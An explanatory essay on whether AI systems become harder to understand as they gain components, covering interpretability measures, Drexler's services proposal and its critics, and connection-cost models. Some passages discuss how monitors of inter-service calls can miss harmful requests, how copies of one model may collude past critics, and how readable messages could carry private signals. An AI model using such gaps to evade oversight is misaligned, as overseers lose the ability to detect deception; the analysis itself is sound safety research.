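# Do AI systems become harder to understand as they gain components?

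## What it means for understanding to depend on size

Whether an AI system becomes harder to understand as it grows depends on what grows and on what counts as understanding it. Developers can enlarge a single neural network, connect several networks, or set many copies of one model to work as a team. Many people expect each of these changes to make the system harder to understand. Sarkar (2022), for example, writes in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanation will become "increasingly and perhaps intractably challenging" as models grow.

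A company that wants a long safety report on a chemical plant could have one large model write all of it, or divide the work among fifty small models, with some searching documents, some checking figures and others drafting chapters. Suppose the report gives a wrong figure for the chlorine on site. If one large model wrote the report, an investigator has only one model to examine, but it is a network of billions of unlabelled numbers. If fifty small models wrote it, the investigator can read the messages they exchanged and test each model on its own small job, but may find that every model did its job correctly and that the error arose because one reported tonnes and the next assumed kilograms.

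Much larger teams already exist. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a run at the AI company Anthropic in which 1,000 agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999.

### Components, interfaces and interactions

A component is a part of a system that an observer can describe and test separately, such as a unit in a network, a specialist sub-network, a reasoning step or an agent. An interface is the channel through which one component passes information or requests to another. In the Fermat run, each agent worked on its own isolated virtual machine, and the interfaces were a shared repository for the proof files and a database where agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Two components interact when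 the behaviour of one depends on what the other does.

Components can affect each other outside the interfaces their designers planned. When Martin and colleagues put 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out. One agent's memory use affected all the others, and someone reading the messages between agents would not have seen this.

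What counts as a component is partly the observer's choice. The social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, noted that scientists stop dividing a system at a somewhat arbitrary point; for some purposes an astronomer can treat a whole galaxy as elementary. The choice is harder for neural networks. Single units are the obvious parts, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the computation may divide more naturally into other parts. The same network can therefore have different component counts, depending on how it is divided.

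A modular system is one whose components interact mainly through a limited set of identifiable channels. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room but slowly between rooms, so after a few hours the cubicles in each room share one temperature while the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperature of the whole building, however many cubicles it has. The less heat the room walls let through, the better this shortcut works.

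Component-level interpretability is how well an observer can explain or predict what one component does, and whole-system interpretability is how well they can do so for the assembled system. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made nearly the same distinction within single models. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can work through every calculation to the answer in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these tests, and keeps decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. A linear model with ten thousand meaningful weights is decomposable but not simulatable, because it has too many calculations for a person to work through in reasonable time.

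Simon argued that even someone who knows the parts of a system and the laws of their interaction may struggle to infer the whole. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe how this happens with agents. A small early error can grow as it passes through dependent tasks, so explaining any single step well may not explain the failure. Critics from systems theory conclude that studying parts separately loses sight of collective behaviour. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) replies that identifying separate factors is a necessary step, just as biologists study individual genes to understand life. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) likewise holds that the individual level must be legible and predictable before anyone makes claims about how it shapes the collective.

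That reply seems only half right. Someone who wants to know which changes to an agent would alter the team needs to understand the agent, but a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing the path of any one molecule.

### Four kinds of growth

"More components" can mean at least four things.

- One network gets larger, with more units or more layers.
- Designers split a fixed amount of function among more components, so that each does less. Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI from many limited services relies on splitting.
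- They add further components of the same size, so that the total amount of function grows too.
- They add identical copies of a component they already have.

There is no reason to expect all four to follow the same curve. Splitting makes each component simpler but multiplies the interfaces, so difficulty could fall at first and rise later. Adding components of the same size doesn't make any of them simpler. If the components are identical copies, an observer who understands one understands them all, and only has to learn how they affect one another. There may be nothing to learn if the copies work on separate inputs, but there may also be a great deal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted global outcomes, and identical copies presumably share their quirks.

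How quickly a model becomes harder to understand as it grows can depend on whether a person wants to follow one answer or take in the whole model. Lipton observes that a decision tree's total size may grow much faster than the path from its first question to an answer. A balanced tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions before each answer has 1,024 endpoints, and one that asks twenty has 1,048,576. Going from ten questions to twenty doubles what a person must read to follow one answer, but multiplies what they must read to take in the whole tree by about a thousand.

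The number of components and their size can also affect understanding differently, which a single figure for "size" would hide. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, which are sets of models that vote on an answer. Shrinking the decision trees in an ensemble did not by itself make explanations easy to compute, but limiting the number of trees did. They therefore favour fewer, deeper trees over many shallow ones.

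Experiments do not always keep the kinds of growth separate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent that serves a whole group with a team in which each user has an agent, on everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. The group did worse with separate agents in all four test environments. Moving from one agent to a team resembles splitting, but it also adds full-sized agents. The experiment also measured only outcomes, and a team that performs badly may still be easy to understand.

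### Predicting a system without explaining it

An observer can predict what a system will do without knowing how it does it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. After about 10,000 passes through 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered nearly all the other pairs correctly too. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can now predict that its answer to 60 + 70 will be 17, but they are relying on their knowledge of the task and the network's track record. The network does not use the obvious method of adding the numbers and then subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

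The network does trigonometry. It represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for a handful of whole numbers $k$. Call this angle $\alpha$, and call the matching angle for the second number $\beta$. The network combines the two through the schoolbook identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and its counterpart for sines, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by adding up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the different $k$. Every one of these cosines equals 1 when $c$ is correct, and for other candidates they largely cancel. Five frequencies do nearly all the work. When Nanda and colleagues removed them, performance fell to chance; when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly.

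Researchers have since revised the explanation, but its predictions about the outputs are the same, so someone who watched only the outputs would have had no reason to revise it. Other researchers found networks that do the same sums by a different method. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a "clock" circuit, which adds the two angles and needs multiplication to do so, and a "pizza" circuit, which adds the two points on the circle as vectors. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, then argued that both are versions of one more abstract procedure. In this procedure, each unit responds to a cluster of neighboring answers on a circle that includes the correct one, and the clusters from several circles together identify the correct answer.

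Looking inside a system does not automatically settle the matter either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formulas account for 0.81 of the variance in artificial pizza data, and the pizza formulas account for the same share in artificial clock data, so a good fit alone cannot distinguish the two.

The difference matters when conditions change. Lipton describes a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who gets aggressive treatment, the predictions would fail, and the model's past accuracy would not reveal this in advance. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical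 goals.

### Five measures of difficulty

Research on size and understanding relies on several measures, and they can disagree about the same system.

Human prediction accuracy is the most direct measure of understanding. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activate a given unit in a vision network and nine that barely activate it. They then asked which of two new images would activate the unit more. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would score 50%. Across 767 units in nine networks, people were right about 80% of the time when the examples were natural photographs. However, the new images were the most extreme available in how strongly or weakly they activated the unit, and scores dropped sharply with less extreme ones. The test also covers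 one unit at a time, so a person could score perfectly on every unit and still not know what the network will do.

In other tests, people use a complete explanation. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants had to work out a system's response, check a suggested response, and judge whether changing the input would make a suggested response right or wrong. The experimenters varied the explanation's length, the new concepts in it, and the repetition of terms, so length was only one of the features that could make it hard to use.

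Computing time can measure how hard it is to explain a model's answers, but not whether a person can understand the explanation. One kind of explanation that Bassan and colleagues study is a "sufficient reason", a set of input features that fixes the answer whatever values the remaining features take. They ask how the time needed to find or check such a set grows with the model. This gives exact theorems, but only about the worst case, and a computer may quickly produce an explanation that runs to thousands of features.

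A third approach counts the units in the circuit that carries out a behaviour. The result depends on what the analyst treats as a unit. The addition network has 512 hidden units in its main processing layer and five important frequencies, so its computation could be counted as 512 pieces or as five. Analysts had no way to see that the second count was possible until Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometry in the network.

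Success in tracing a fault is probably the measure closest to what an investigator wants, which is to find out which component went wrong in a failed run, and when. But it leaves out runs that end well for bad reasons, because nobody inspects them. It also assumes that a component was at fault, whereas in the case of the tonnes and kilograms both components worked and the failure came from a mismatch between them.

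People can accurately forecast the outcome for a large population even if nobody can say what any one member did. Simon's thermometers, for example, give the temperature of each room but don't show how the heat moved between the cubicles.

### The shape of the curve

Let $D(n)$ be the difficulty, on one chosen measure, of understanding a system with $n$ components. $D$ is monotonic if it never falls as $n$ grows, or if it never rises. People commonly expect that $D$ never falls, meaning $D(m) \geq D(n)$ whenever $m > n$.

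Whether a model becomes harder to understand as it grows depends partly on how the terms are defined. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) includes in its definition of model size the property that interpretability decreases as size increases. This rules out counterexamples, because a quantity that grew without making the model harder to interpret would not count as size. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, define a transparent model as one whose parts a reader can understand independently and then combine two at a time, and for that reason they expect transparency to survive growth. Neither definition is evidence about real readers, for whom the findings are mixed. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) found the results on size limited and conflicting, partly because most studies tested how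 easily people could parse a model, while others took into account what people already knew about the subject.

If difficulty is not monotonic, it can be lowest at intermediate sizes, which the two opposing effects of splitting might cause. Or it can be highest there, if an observer can follow every message among three agents but not among thirty, and thirty thousand behave regularly enough for statistics to describe them. Difficulty can also change direction more than once, as in the curve that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah has sketched for single networks. A curve that rises and then flattens is still monotonic because it never falls, but it contradicts the claim that systems get steadily harder to understand. A curve that rises, falls and then flattens is not monotonic.

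One sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that AI systems always become harder to understand as they grow. McCracken and colleagues supply one for a narrow measure, the number of distinct frequencies a network uses. Simple networks with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of their inputs use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, so 29 for addition modulo 59. When the researchers added layers, the networks used far fewer, and the number needed grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. By this measure, the larger networks are simpler. Comparing two sizes can show that the count falls, but it takes at least three to show that the trend bends, and more to locate the bend. The networks tested had one to four layers, so the count at forty might be lower still, the same, or higher again.

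The counterexample must also use the same task and the same measure, and change only size. The Fermat run does not qualify because more than size changed. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, took 11 days and produced a proof seven times as long as the larger team's. The larger team therefore left readers less to read, but it also ran on a newer model, used different tools and started with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved.

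## The case for building AI from many limited services

For years, much AI safety research pictured advanced AI as a single agent that learns, plans and acts on its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) instead describes a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a limited task, such as translating a sentence or checking a design, with limited time and computing power. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can eventually handle anything a general agent could. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

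Drexler's report is mostly about safety and forecasting, but he also argues that people can understand a collection of limited services well enough to control it, even if nobody knows how any of the services work inside. Functional transparency means knowing what components do and what they exchange, without knowing how they compute it. If he is right, the same functions are easier to understand when they are divided among many components than when one component performs them all.

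Drexler points out that developers make structured systems by joining components rather than by splitting a unified system, and that people who start from a unified system and ask how to cut it up tend to get confused. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate parts for vision, planning and speech because engineers built it from them. Drexler also compares such systems with black boxes. He maintains that a black box doing a job with naturally separate parts will reproduce those parts internally and merely hide how they fit together.

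### From opaque parts to a readable whole

Drexler starts by conceding that deep learning produces networks whose internal encodings are often incomprehensible, and he thinks it would be unwise to count on this changing. This does little to weaken his argument, because the rest of it depends on what happens at the boundaries of components.

Developers can control what information goes into a service. Information missing from both its training data and the inputs it receives in use will also be missing from its outputs, unless the service can infer it. Inference has limits. For example, nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The same limit applies to a chain of services, because a component "cannot transfer information that it does not have", however it encodes its messages.

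Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be some fact, $Y$ everything a service receives and $Z$ what it sends on, and suppose the service has no other access to $X$. Then

$$I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of intelligence inside the service can change this.

The premise is therefore sound, but an auditor can easily misapply it. Suppose one service at a chemical plant holds the maintenance log, which identifies pumps only by number, and another holds the site plan, which shows the chemical in each pump. Neither service alone can reveal that a chlorine pump failed last week, but a third service that receives both documents can. An auditor who tested only the first two, one at a time, would wrongly conclude that the system could not disclose the failure.

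Drexler also expects training on a narrow task to limit what a service can do. A vision system will not prove theorems and a translation system will not steer a car, because developers optimise for cost and speed, which tends to remove abilities that use resources without helping with the task. Developers can encourage this by giving a service an efficient outside tool during training. The service then does not need to develop the same ability internally, and observers can see each time it calls the tool.

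Drexler's own example of translation casts doubt on this premise. Good translation requires knowledge of sports, technical subjects and human motives, so he expects translation services to draw on very broad knowledge. He argues that they can still be safe because they have the narrow task of taking in text and returning text. He even expects the most efficient division of expertise among modules to have soft boundaries, which developers would choose for performance and not to restrict any module. A narrow task limits a service's purpose, which is a weaker assurance than a limit on what the service could do.

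Observers can also watch the traffic between components. Drexler's example is a system that organises food production. Calls to services for cooking and delivery would be unsurprising, but calls to services for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning. Watching the calls only works if the services are separate and somebody knows what each one is for. If the messages are unreadable, observers can train another network to extract a particular kind of information from them. Success shows that the information is there, while failure is weaker evidence that it is absent. Drexler excludes messages that are deliberately obscured.

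Together, these premises are supposed to let people understand the whole system by its functions. Developers can test each component alone, test the assembled system, and reuse components that have proved reliable. A model that predicts human preferences, for example, is easier to test by itself than inside an agent whose goals might give it an incentive to deceive.

The argument is weakest in its step from parts to whole, as Drexler partly admits. Stable components can together implement any kind of mechanism, so "some configurations of components could exhibit problematic emergent behaviors". Linked services might even behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler expects developers to notice and avoid arrangements that behave unexpectedly, perhaps with help from AI analysis, and he thinks this is easier than confining a self-modifying agent.

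That may well be true, but it is a comparison with a very hard problem. It gives developers no way to predict from descriptions of the components which arrangements will misbehave, and if they have to learn from experience, some of the misbehavior will surprise them. Drexler argues from design principles and offers no experiment on how well people understand a system of services, or on how their understanding changes as the number of services grows.

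### Whether readable systems can compete

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler over several months and remained sceptical. *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) argues that it is hard to make each service safe if the services are powerful, and hard to combine them into something that performs as well as a unified agent if they are weak.

Drexler argues that strongly optimising a powerful service for a limited task narrows its behaviour, because time and computing power used for anything else are wasted. He also argues that combining separate components often makes a system more capable. For example, children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a driving system trained only on roads may handle them badly. A system that can also use a separate, widely trained model of human behaviour should do better.

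Ngo accepts modules but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each one does and how it communicates with the others. He expects systems under that requirement to lose to systems that learn their own internal arrangement, because people are not clever enough to understand the best arrangement. As evidence, he notes that end-to-end training, in which developers adjust a whole system at once to improve its final output, was already beating other approaches on relatively simple tasks. He also doubts that every task divides neatly. For example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind to write his comments, and he could not see how separate services would share the work of understanding an idea.

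Drexler accepts that end-to-end training is powerful, but doubts that it could cover every task, because it is hard to specify the inputs, outputs and scoring rule that would train one undifferentiated system to converse, drive and do AI research, all well. He also cites a translation network in which thousands of small sub-networks, called experts, came to handle different parts of the work during training.

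That last example seems to support Ngo's argument at least as much as Drexler's. Drexler himself says the experts specialised in peculiar aspects of syntax and meaning. Training can evidently divide work among components, but people may not be able to name what each component does. Ngo observes that if a service doesn't have to perform a specific, known task, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service without being any safer.

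Something also has to choose the services and combine them. Ngo worries that an overseer service that could do this for any task would need to know a lot about the world and follow long plans, which would make it much like the general agent Drexler wants to avoid. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too. In that case, their disagreement is again about how well such a divided system would perform.

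Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a discussion under his summary of Drexler's report. He expected that, with enough data, computing power and model capacity, an opaque and well-integrated system would outperform a modular one on any particular task. He agreed that the modular system would cope better with conditions unlike those in training. Drexler replied that areas such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning inherently have few links, so integrating them would help little. He added that developers could jointly tune services that often work together, or let them communicate through opaque vectors (lists of numbers with no evident meaning).

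But integrating services more tightly makes them somewhat less transparent. Shah answered that it becomes harder to work out what information a given service lacks, or to spot malicious behaviour. A reader asked why services could not train one another. For example, a language service might supply a keyboard's auto-correction, several text classifiers and a translator, and each could send its errors back to improve the shared representation of language. Shah broadly agreed that this could work, but worried that the representation would become more specialised to the services using it and less readable to people.

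### A translator and a planner

An example shows what joint training would change. A Brazilian wholesaler receives orders by email in Portuguese and needs a delivery schedule. A translation service turns each email $x$ into an English message $m$, and a planning service turns $m$ into a schedule $y$. At first the developers train the two services separately, scoring the translator against human translations and the planner against good schedules.

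Later they train the pair together and score only the final schedule. They replace the English message with a vector $z$, because the usual training method works by tiny adjustments, and nobody can adjust a word by a tiny amount. If $L$ is the error in the schedule and $\theta$ stands for the translator's internal weights, training changes the weights according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

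No term in this expression measures whether $z$ preserves the email's meaning. Suppose customers who write formally tend to tolerate late deliveries. Training may then lead the translator to record how formal an email is and discard details that don't affect the schedule. The translator would then be doing part of the planning, although nobody designed it to.

| Drexler's assurance | Separate training | Joint training |
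|---|---|---|
| The translator cannot pass on information it lacks | Holds | Holds, but the translator may now hold traces of the scheduling data |
| The translator only translates | Translation tests can check this | Fails |
| People can read the messages | Holds | Fails, though a second network may extract particular facts |
| Developers can test and reuse each service alone | Holds | Mostly fails; they can still test the pair |
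| Observers can see which outside services the pair calls | Holds | Holds |
| Developers can limit time, computing power and memory | Holds | Holds |

Joint training weakens the assurance that a service lacks particular information. The translator's weights depend only on translation data when it is trained separately, but joint training makes them also depend on the schedule's errors, which may reflect how many trucks the company has or when its warehouses open. If twenty services train together, data from any of them can leave traces in the other nineteen, so an auditor checking what one service lacks has to examine the training data of all twenty.

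Codes that a system learns for itself can be readable. Drexler describes a Google system that learned to translate 12 language pairs with a single model. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar vectors in any language, so researchers could see which sentences the system treated as equivalent. However, that system was rewarded in training for preserving meaning, unlike the wholesaler's system.

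The developers could also compromise. They could keep the English message, use a training method that works by trial and error, and minimise

$$L_{\text{schedule}} + \lambda L_{\text{translation}}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on faithful translation. The messages would then stay readable, at some possible cost to the schedules. Even so, a readable message could carry a private signal, for instance if "kindly" came to mark the customers who tolerate delays.

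Developers would lose little performance by keeping messages readable if Drexler is right about sparse links, because services would gain little from a private code. If Ngo and Shah are right, the loss would be large, and competition will push developers to abandon readable messages. Another commenter under Shah's summary suggested testing this by connecting the internal layers of two networks that do different jobs, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, and seeing how strong the connections become in training. Weak connections would support Drexler's view, at least for that pair of tasks.

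### General-purpose models as components

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. After GPT-4 was released, he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a single general agent would bring needless complexity. But he added that developers can quite easily adapt general models to focused roles.

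Drexler's revised proposal, which he calls the open agency model, defines components by role. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, humans help to choose, and further systems carry out the chosen plan and monitor the results. He stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", since a large model of any ability could fill any or all of the roles. The transparency comes mainly from the plans, which must be explicit because other components act on them. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. He adds only "with caveats" that humans may be able to interpret the plans too.

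By June 2025, Drexler was describing even the generalist as a specialised role in *AI Prospects*, his series of online essays. This reasonably describes how developers use general models, but it does not restore the 2019 premise that a component will reliably lack abilities far from its task. A general model that writes delivery schedules may also have a good deal of knowledge about chemistry. Developers can limit its instructions, budget, access to tools and authority to act, but those limits restrict its job without removing that knowledge.

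General models also weaken two of the other premises. A model trained on a large share of public text lacks little public information, so the rule about missing information mostly protects private facts, such as the wholesaler's customer records. And watching which services a system calls reveals less if one model supplies most of them. In the food example, the requests for a recipe and for a neurotoxin might go to the same model, so an observer would have to read them to tell them apart. If the system organising the food were itself a general model, it might not need to make the second request.

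Drexler argues that more components help directly in one respect: collusion becomes harder as their number and diversity grow, because a single critic can expose a deception. Suppose each critic independently misses a deceptive answer 30% of the time. Four critics will then all miss it $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, of the time. But if the four are copies of one model and share the same blind spot, they may all miss it 30% of the time, and adding a fifth copy would not help. Drexler answers that developers can make models differ through training and prompting. His argument does not settle the empirical question of whether different prompts make copies of one model independent enough. Critics might also reject a bad answer without anyone learning why the system produced it, so catching a deception does not necessarily make the system easier to understand.

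*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026) restates the position with more confidence. It argues that systems made of several components have become dominant, and that people can trust their results because of how tasks and oversight are arranged, without a guarantee that every component is reliable. Anyone checking such a system therefore has to understand the arrangement. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) had already added limited communication channels to Drexler's 2019 list of conditions that discourage collusion, and recommended that designers link each component to only a few others. Drexler offers this as a way to prevent collusion and unwanted dependencies, but it would also leave an observer with fewer connections to follow.

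## How connections add to what must be understood

Drexler's advice to link each component to only a few others becomes more important as a system grows, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of components. The number of pairs among $n$ components is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which comes to 45 for 10 components and 4,950 for 100. An observer with ten times as many components to study therefore has 110 times as many pairs.

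Some effects need more than two components. Suppose the report on the chemical plant contains an error only when the search model finds an old inventory, the checking model has run out of time and the drafting model rounds its figures. Testing any two of these models together would never reveal the error. If every combination of components could have its own effect, the observer would have to consider all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ components, which is 1,024 for 10 components and about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for 100.

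Simon shows how much it helps if components can be studied one at a time. In his example, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who can only test complete combinations needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials separately and needs about 500. Both safes have ten dials, but on the faulty one the burglar can tell when a dial is correct regardless of how the others are set.

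### What splitting saves and what it costs

The following model is an illustration with invented costs. Designers have split a system of size 100 into $n$ equal components. Understanding one component costs an observer the square of its size, and understanding the connection between two components costs 2. If every pair has a connection, the total is

$$n\left(\frac{100}{n}\right)^2 + 2\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{10{,}000}{n} + n(n-1)$$

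The first term falls as the components get smaller, and the second rises as the connections multiply. The total is 10,000 for the undivided system and 1,090 for ten components, and it is lowest, at about 860, with 17. Beyond that, the extra connections add more to the total than the smaller components take away, and at 100 components it is back to 10,000.

If each component connects to only three others, there are $3n/2$ connections and the total is $10{,}000/n + 3n$. The total is now lowest at about 58 components, and going on to 100 adds little to it. When each component has few connections, designers can split a system much more finely before the total starts to rise, and it rises less if they split too far.

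Suppose designers add components of size 10 instead of splitting anything. Each one adds 100 to what must be understood, so the total for $n$ components is $100n + n(n-1)$ if every pair has a connection. The total only rises as $n$ grows, because adding a component doesn't make the others any smaller.

| Components | Split, every pair connected | Split, three partners each | Added, every pair connected |
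|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,090 | 1,030 | 1,090 |
| 17 | 860 | 639 | 1,972 |
| 58 | 3,478 | 346 | 9,106 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 400 | 19,900 |

The U-shaped curve in the second column depends on the assumption that a large component is disproportionately hard to understand. If the effort to understand a component were equal to its size rather than the square of its size, the total effort for all components would be 100 however finely designers split the system. Every split would then add connections without making the components easier to understand in total.

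It also depends on cheap interfaces. The square of a component's size $s$ can be written as

$$s^2 = s + 2\cdot\frac{s(s-1)}{2}$$

so a component of size $s$ costs as much as $s$ tiny parts that cost 1 each, with a connection costing 2 between every pair of them. This is why the total is 10,000 at both ends of the second column. In this model, an undivided system and 100 fully connected fragments are the same tangle.

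The total is lower in between because each connection adds only 2, however large the components it joins. If every tiny part of one component affected every tiny part of the next, that connection would add $2s^2$, and the total would be 10,000 for any number of components. Splitting a system into components therefore makes it easier to understand only if they affect each other solely through narrow interfaces, as Drexler's services were meant to.

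Splitting a system into many components helps much less when effects depend on combinations of components. If checking each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ components takes 1 unit of effort, and this replaces the effort counted for pairs, the system is easiest to understand with eight components. By 14, it is harder to understand than if it were left whole.

### When connections stay cheap

Few real systems have 4,950 equally important connections. A system avoids them if it is what Simon calls nearly decomposable, like his example of a building with thick and thin walls. He writes the strength of every interaction in a grid, with one row and one column for each component. The system is nearly decomposable if he can order the components so that all the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, one for each group, and every number outside the blocks is below some small $\varepsilon$.

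In the short run, each group therefore behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, what happens in one group depends on the others only in aggregate, which is why one thermometer per room was enough.

Grouping components can greatly reduce what an observer must understand. Suppose 100 components form ten groups of ten. There are 45 pairs within each group, or 450 in all, and 45 pairs of groups. If the groups affect each other only in aggregate, the observer has 495 connections to understand instead of 4,950. In the model above, this would reduce the effort of understanding 100 tiny components from 10,000 to 1,090.

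Simon acknowledges that very few imaginable systems would meet this strong condition. But he thinks it is common in nature, and explains why with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added, the second man takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon concludes that most complex systems we meet will be built from stable groups of parts, because the others would not have had time to evolve.

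Simon's argument is reasonable for organisms and companies but seems weaker for a neural network, because training adjusts all the weights together and does not need to build the network from parts that already work alone. Simon also concedes that his evidence might be biased, since complex systems without such groups may "escape our observation and our understanding".

Even in a nearly decomposable system, a few components may affect almost everything. Simon says that consumers in an economy have strong links to most industries. The lead agent in the Fermat run held a similar position. Such a hub adds only one connection per component, so an observer still doesn't have to study all 4,950 pairs, but one who misunderstands the hub will also misunderstand much of the rest of the system.

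A larger difficulty is that a weak connection can have a strong effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that Simon's 1962 account leaves out non-linear causes, whose effects are out of proportion to their size, and that these are a problem for near-decomposability. A little heat through a wall changes the temperature only a little, but a short message between AI models can have a large effect. If one model sends another the message "all figures are in tonnes" and the message is wrong, every later figure may be out by a factor of a thousand. Observers who want to know whether a team of agents is nearly decomposable should therefore measure how much each group's behaviour changes with the messages it receives, because just counting the messages could be very misleading.

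### Connections that nobody planned

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems whose operators cannot keep track of the connections between components. He sorted these systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, components can affect each other in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little slack, so nobody has time to stop the process or find a substitute for a failed part.

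Perrow regarded universities as complex but loosely coupled. If two university rules interact strangely, people usually have time to work out the result. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and he argued that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen eventually, even with competent staff. In terms of the cost model, interactive complexity increases the number of connections people must understand, while tight coupling limits how much they can understand before the damage occurs.

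Safety devices are components too, and Perrow argued that adding them can create new interactions. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a precaution came loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Adding a monitor that watches every component in a system of 17 raises the number of pairs of components from 136 to 153. If the monitor can also halt components, someone has to know what the other 16 will do when one stops.

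A monitor may still be worth having because it can reveal more than it obscures. Perrow based his argument mainly on accidents, which alone can't show how often complex, tightly coupled systems run for years without one.

### The dispute over module size

Programmers have been splitting systems into components for decades, and their records of what goes wrong provide a rough test of whether components of intermediate size are best. The usual measure is defect density, the number of faults per line of code.

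The software researcher Les Hatton, quoted in Branwen's *Software errors and working memory* (2012), said he had believed for years that splitting a system always improves it. By 1997 he argued instead that defect density is lowest in components of about 200 to 400 lines, whatever the programming language. *Component size*, a university teaching page, suggests that very small components do badly because they need many complicated connections to other components, the same trade-off as in the cost model.

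Hatton's own explanation was based on short-term memory, which holds about seven items. He proposed that a component small enough to fit there is easy to reason about, while one that is too large overflows into long-term memory, where recall is less reliable. A component that is too small wastes the available space. If he was right, there is a component size that people understand best, and the faults programmers make can be used to find it.

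In *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (2000, published 2002), El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues rejected the idea that human memory sets an optimal class size. Earlier studies had put the best size anywhere from 83 statements to 877 lines, and some had found no relationship. Those figures come from different languages and ways of counting, but they are still hard to reconcile with a single limit.

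Their main objection is statistical. Defect density is faults divided by size, so a graph of density against size has size on both axes. Suppose every component has three faults, whether it has 30 lines or 300. The small one then has a density of 0.1 and the large one 0.01, and small components look ten times worse. El-Emam and colleagues give a formula for the correlation that appears between density and size when faults and size are unrelated. In a slightly simplified form, it is

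$$r \approx -\frac{v_s}{\sqrt{v_f^2+v_s^2}}$$

where $v_s$ and $v_f$ are the standard deviations of size and faults, each divided by its mean. If the two vary equally, the correlation is about $-0.71$, which would look like a strong finding in most studies.

They compare this to dividing the lung cancer death rate by the number of packs smoked per day. The result is a U-shaped curve on which the best amount to smoke is about three quarters of a pack a day.

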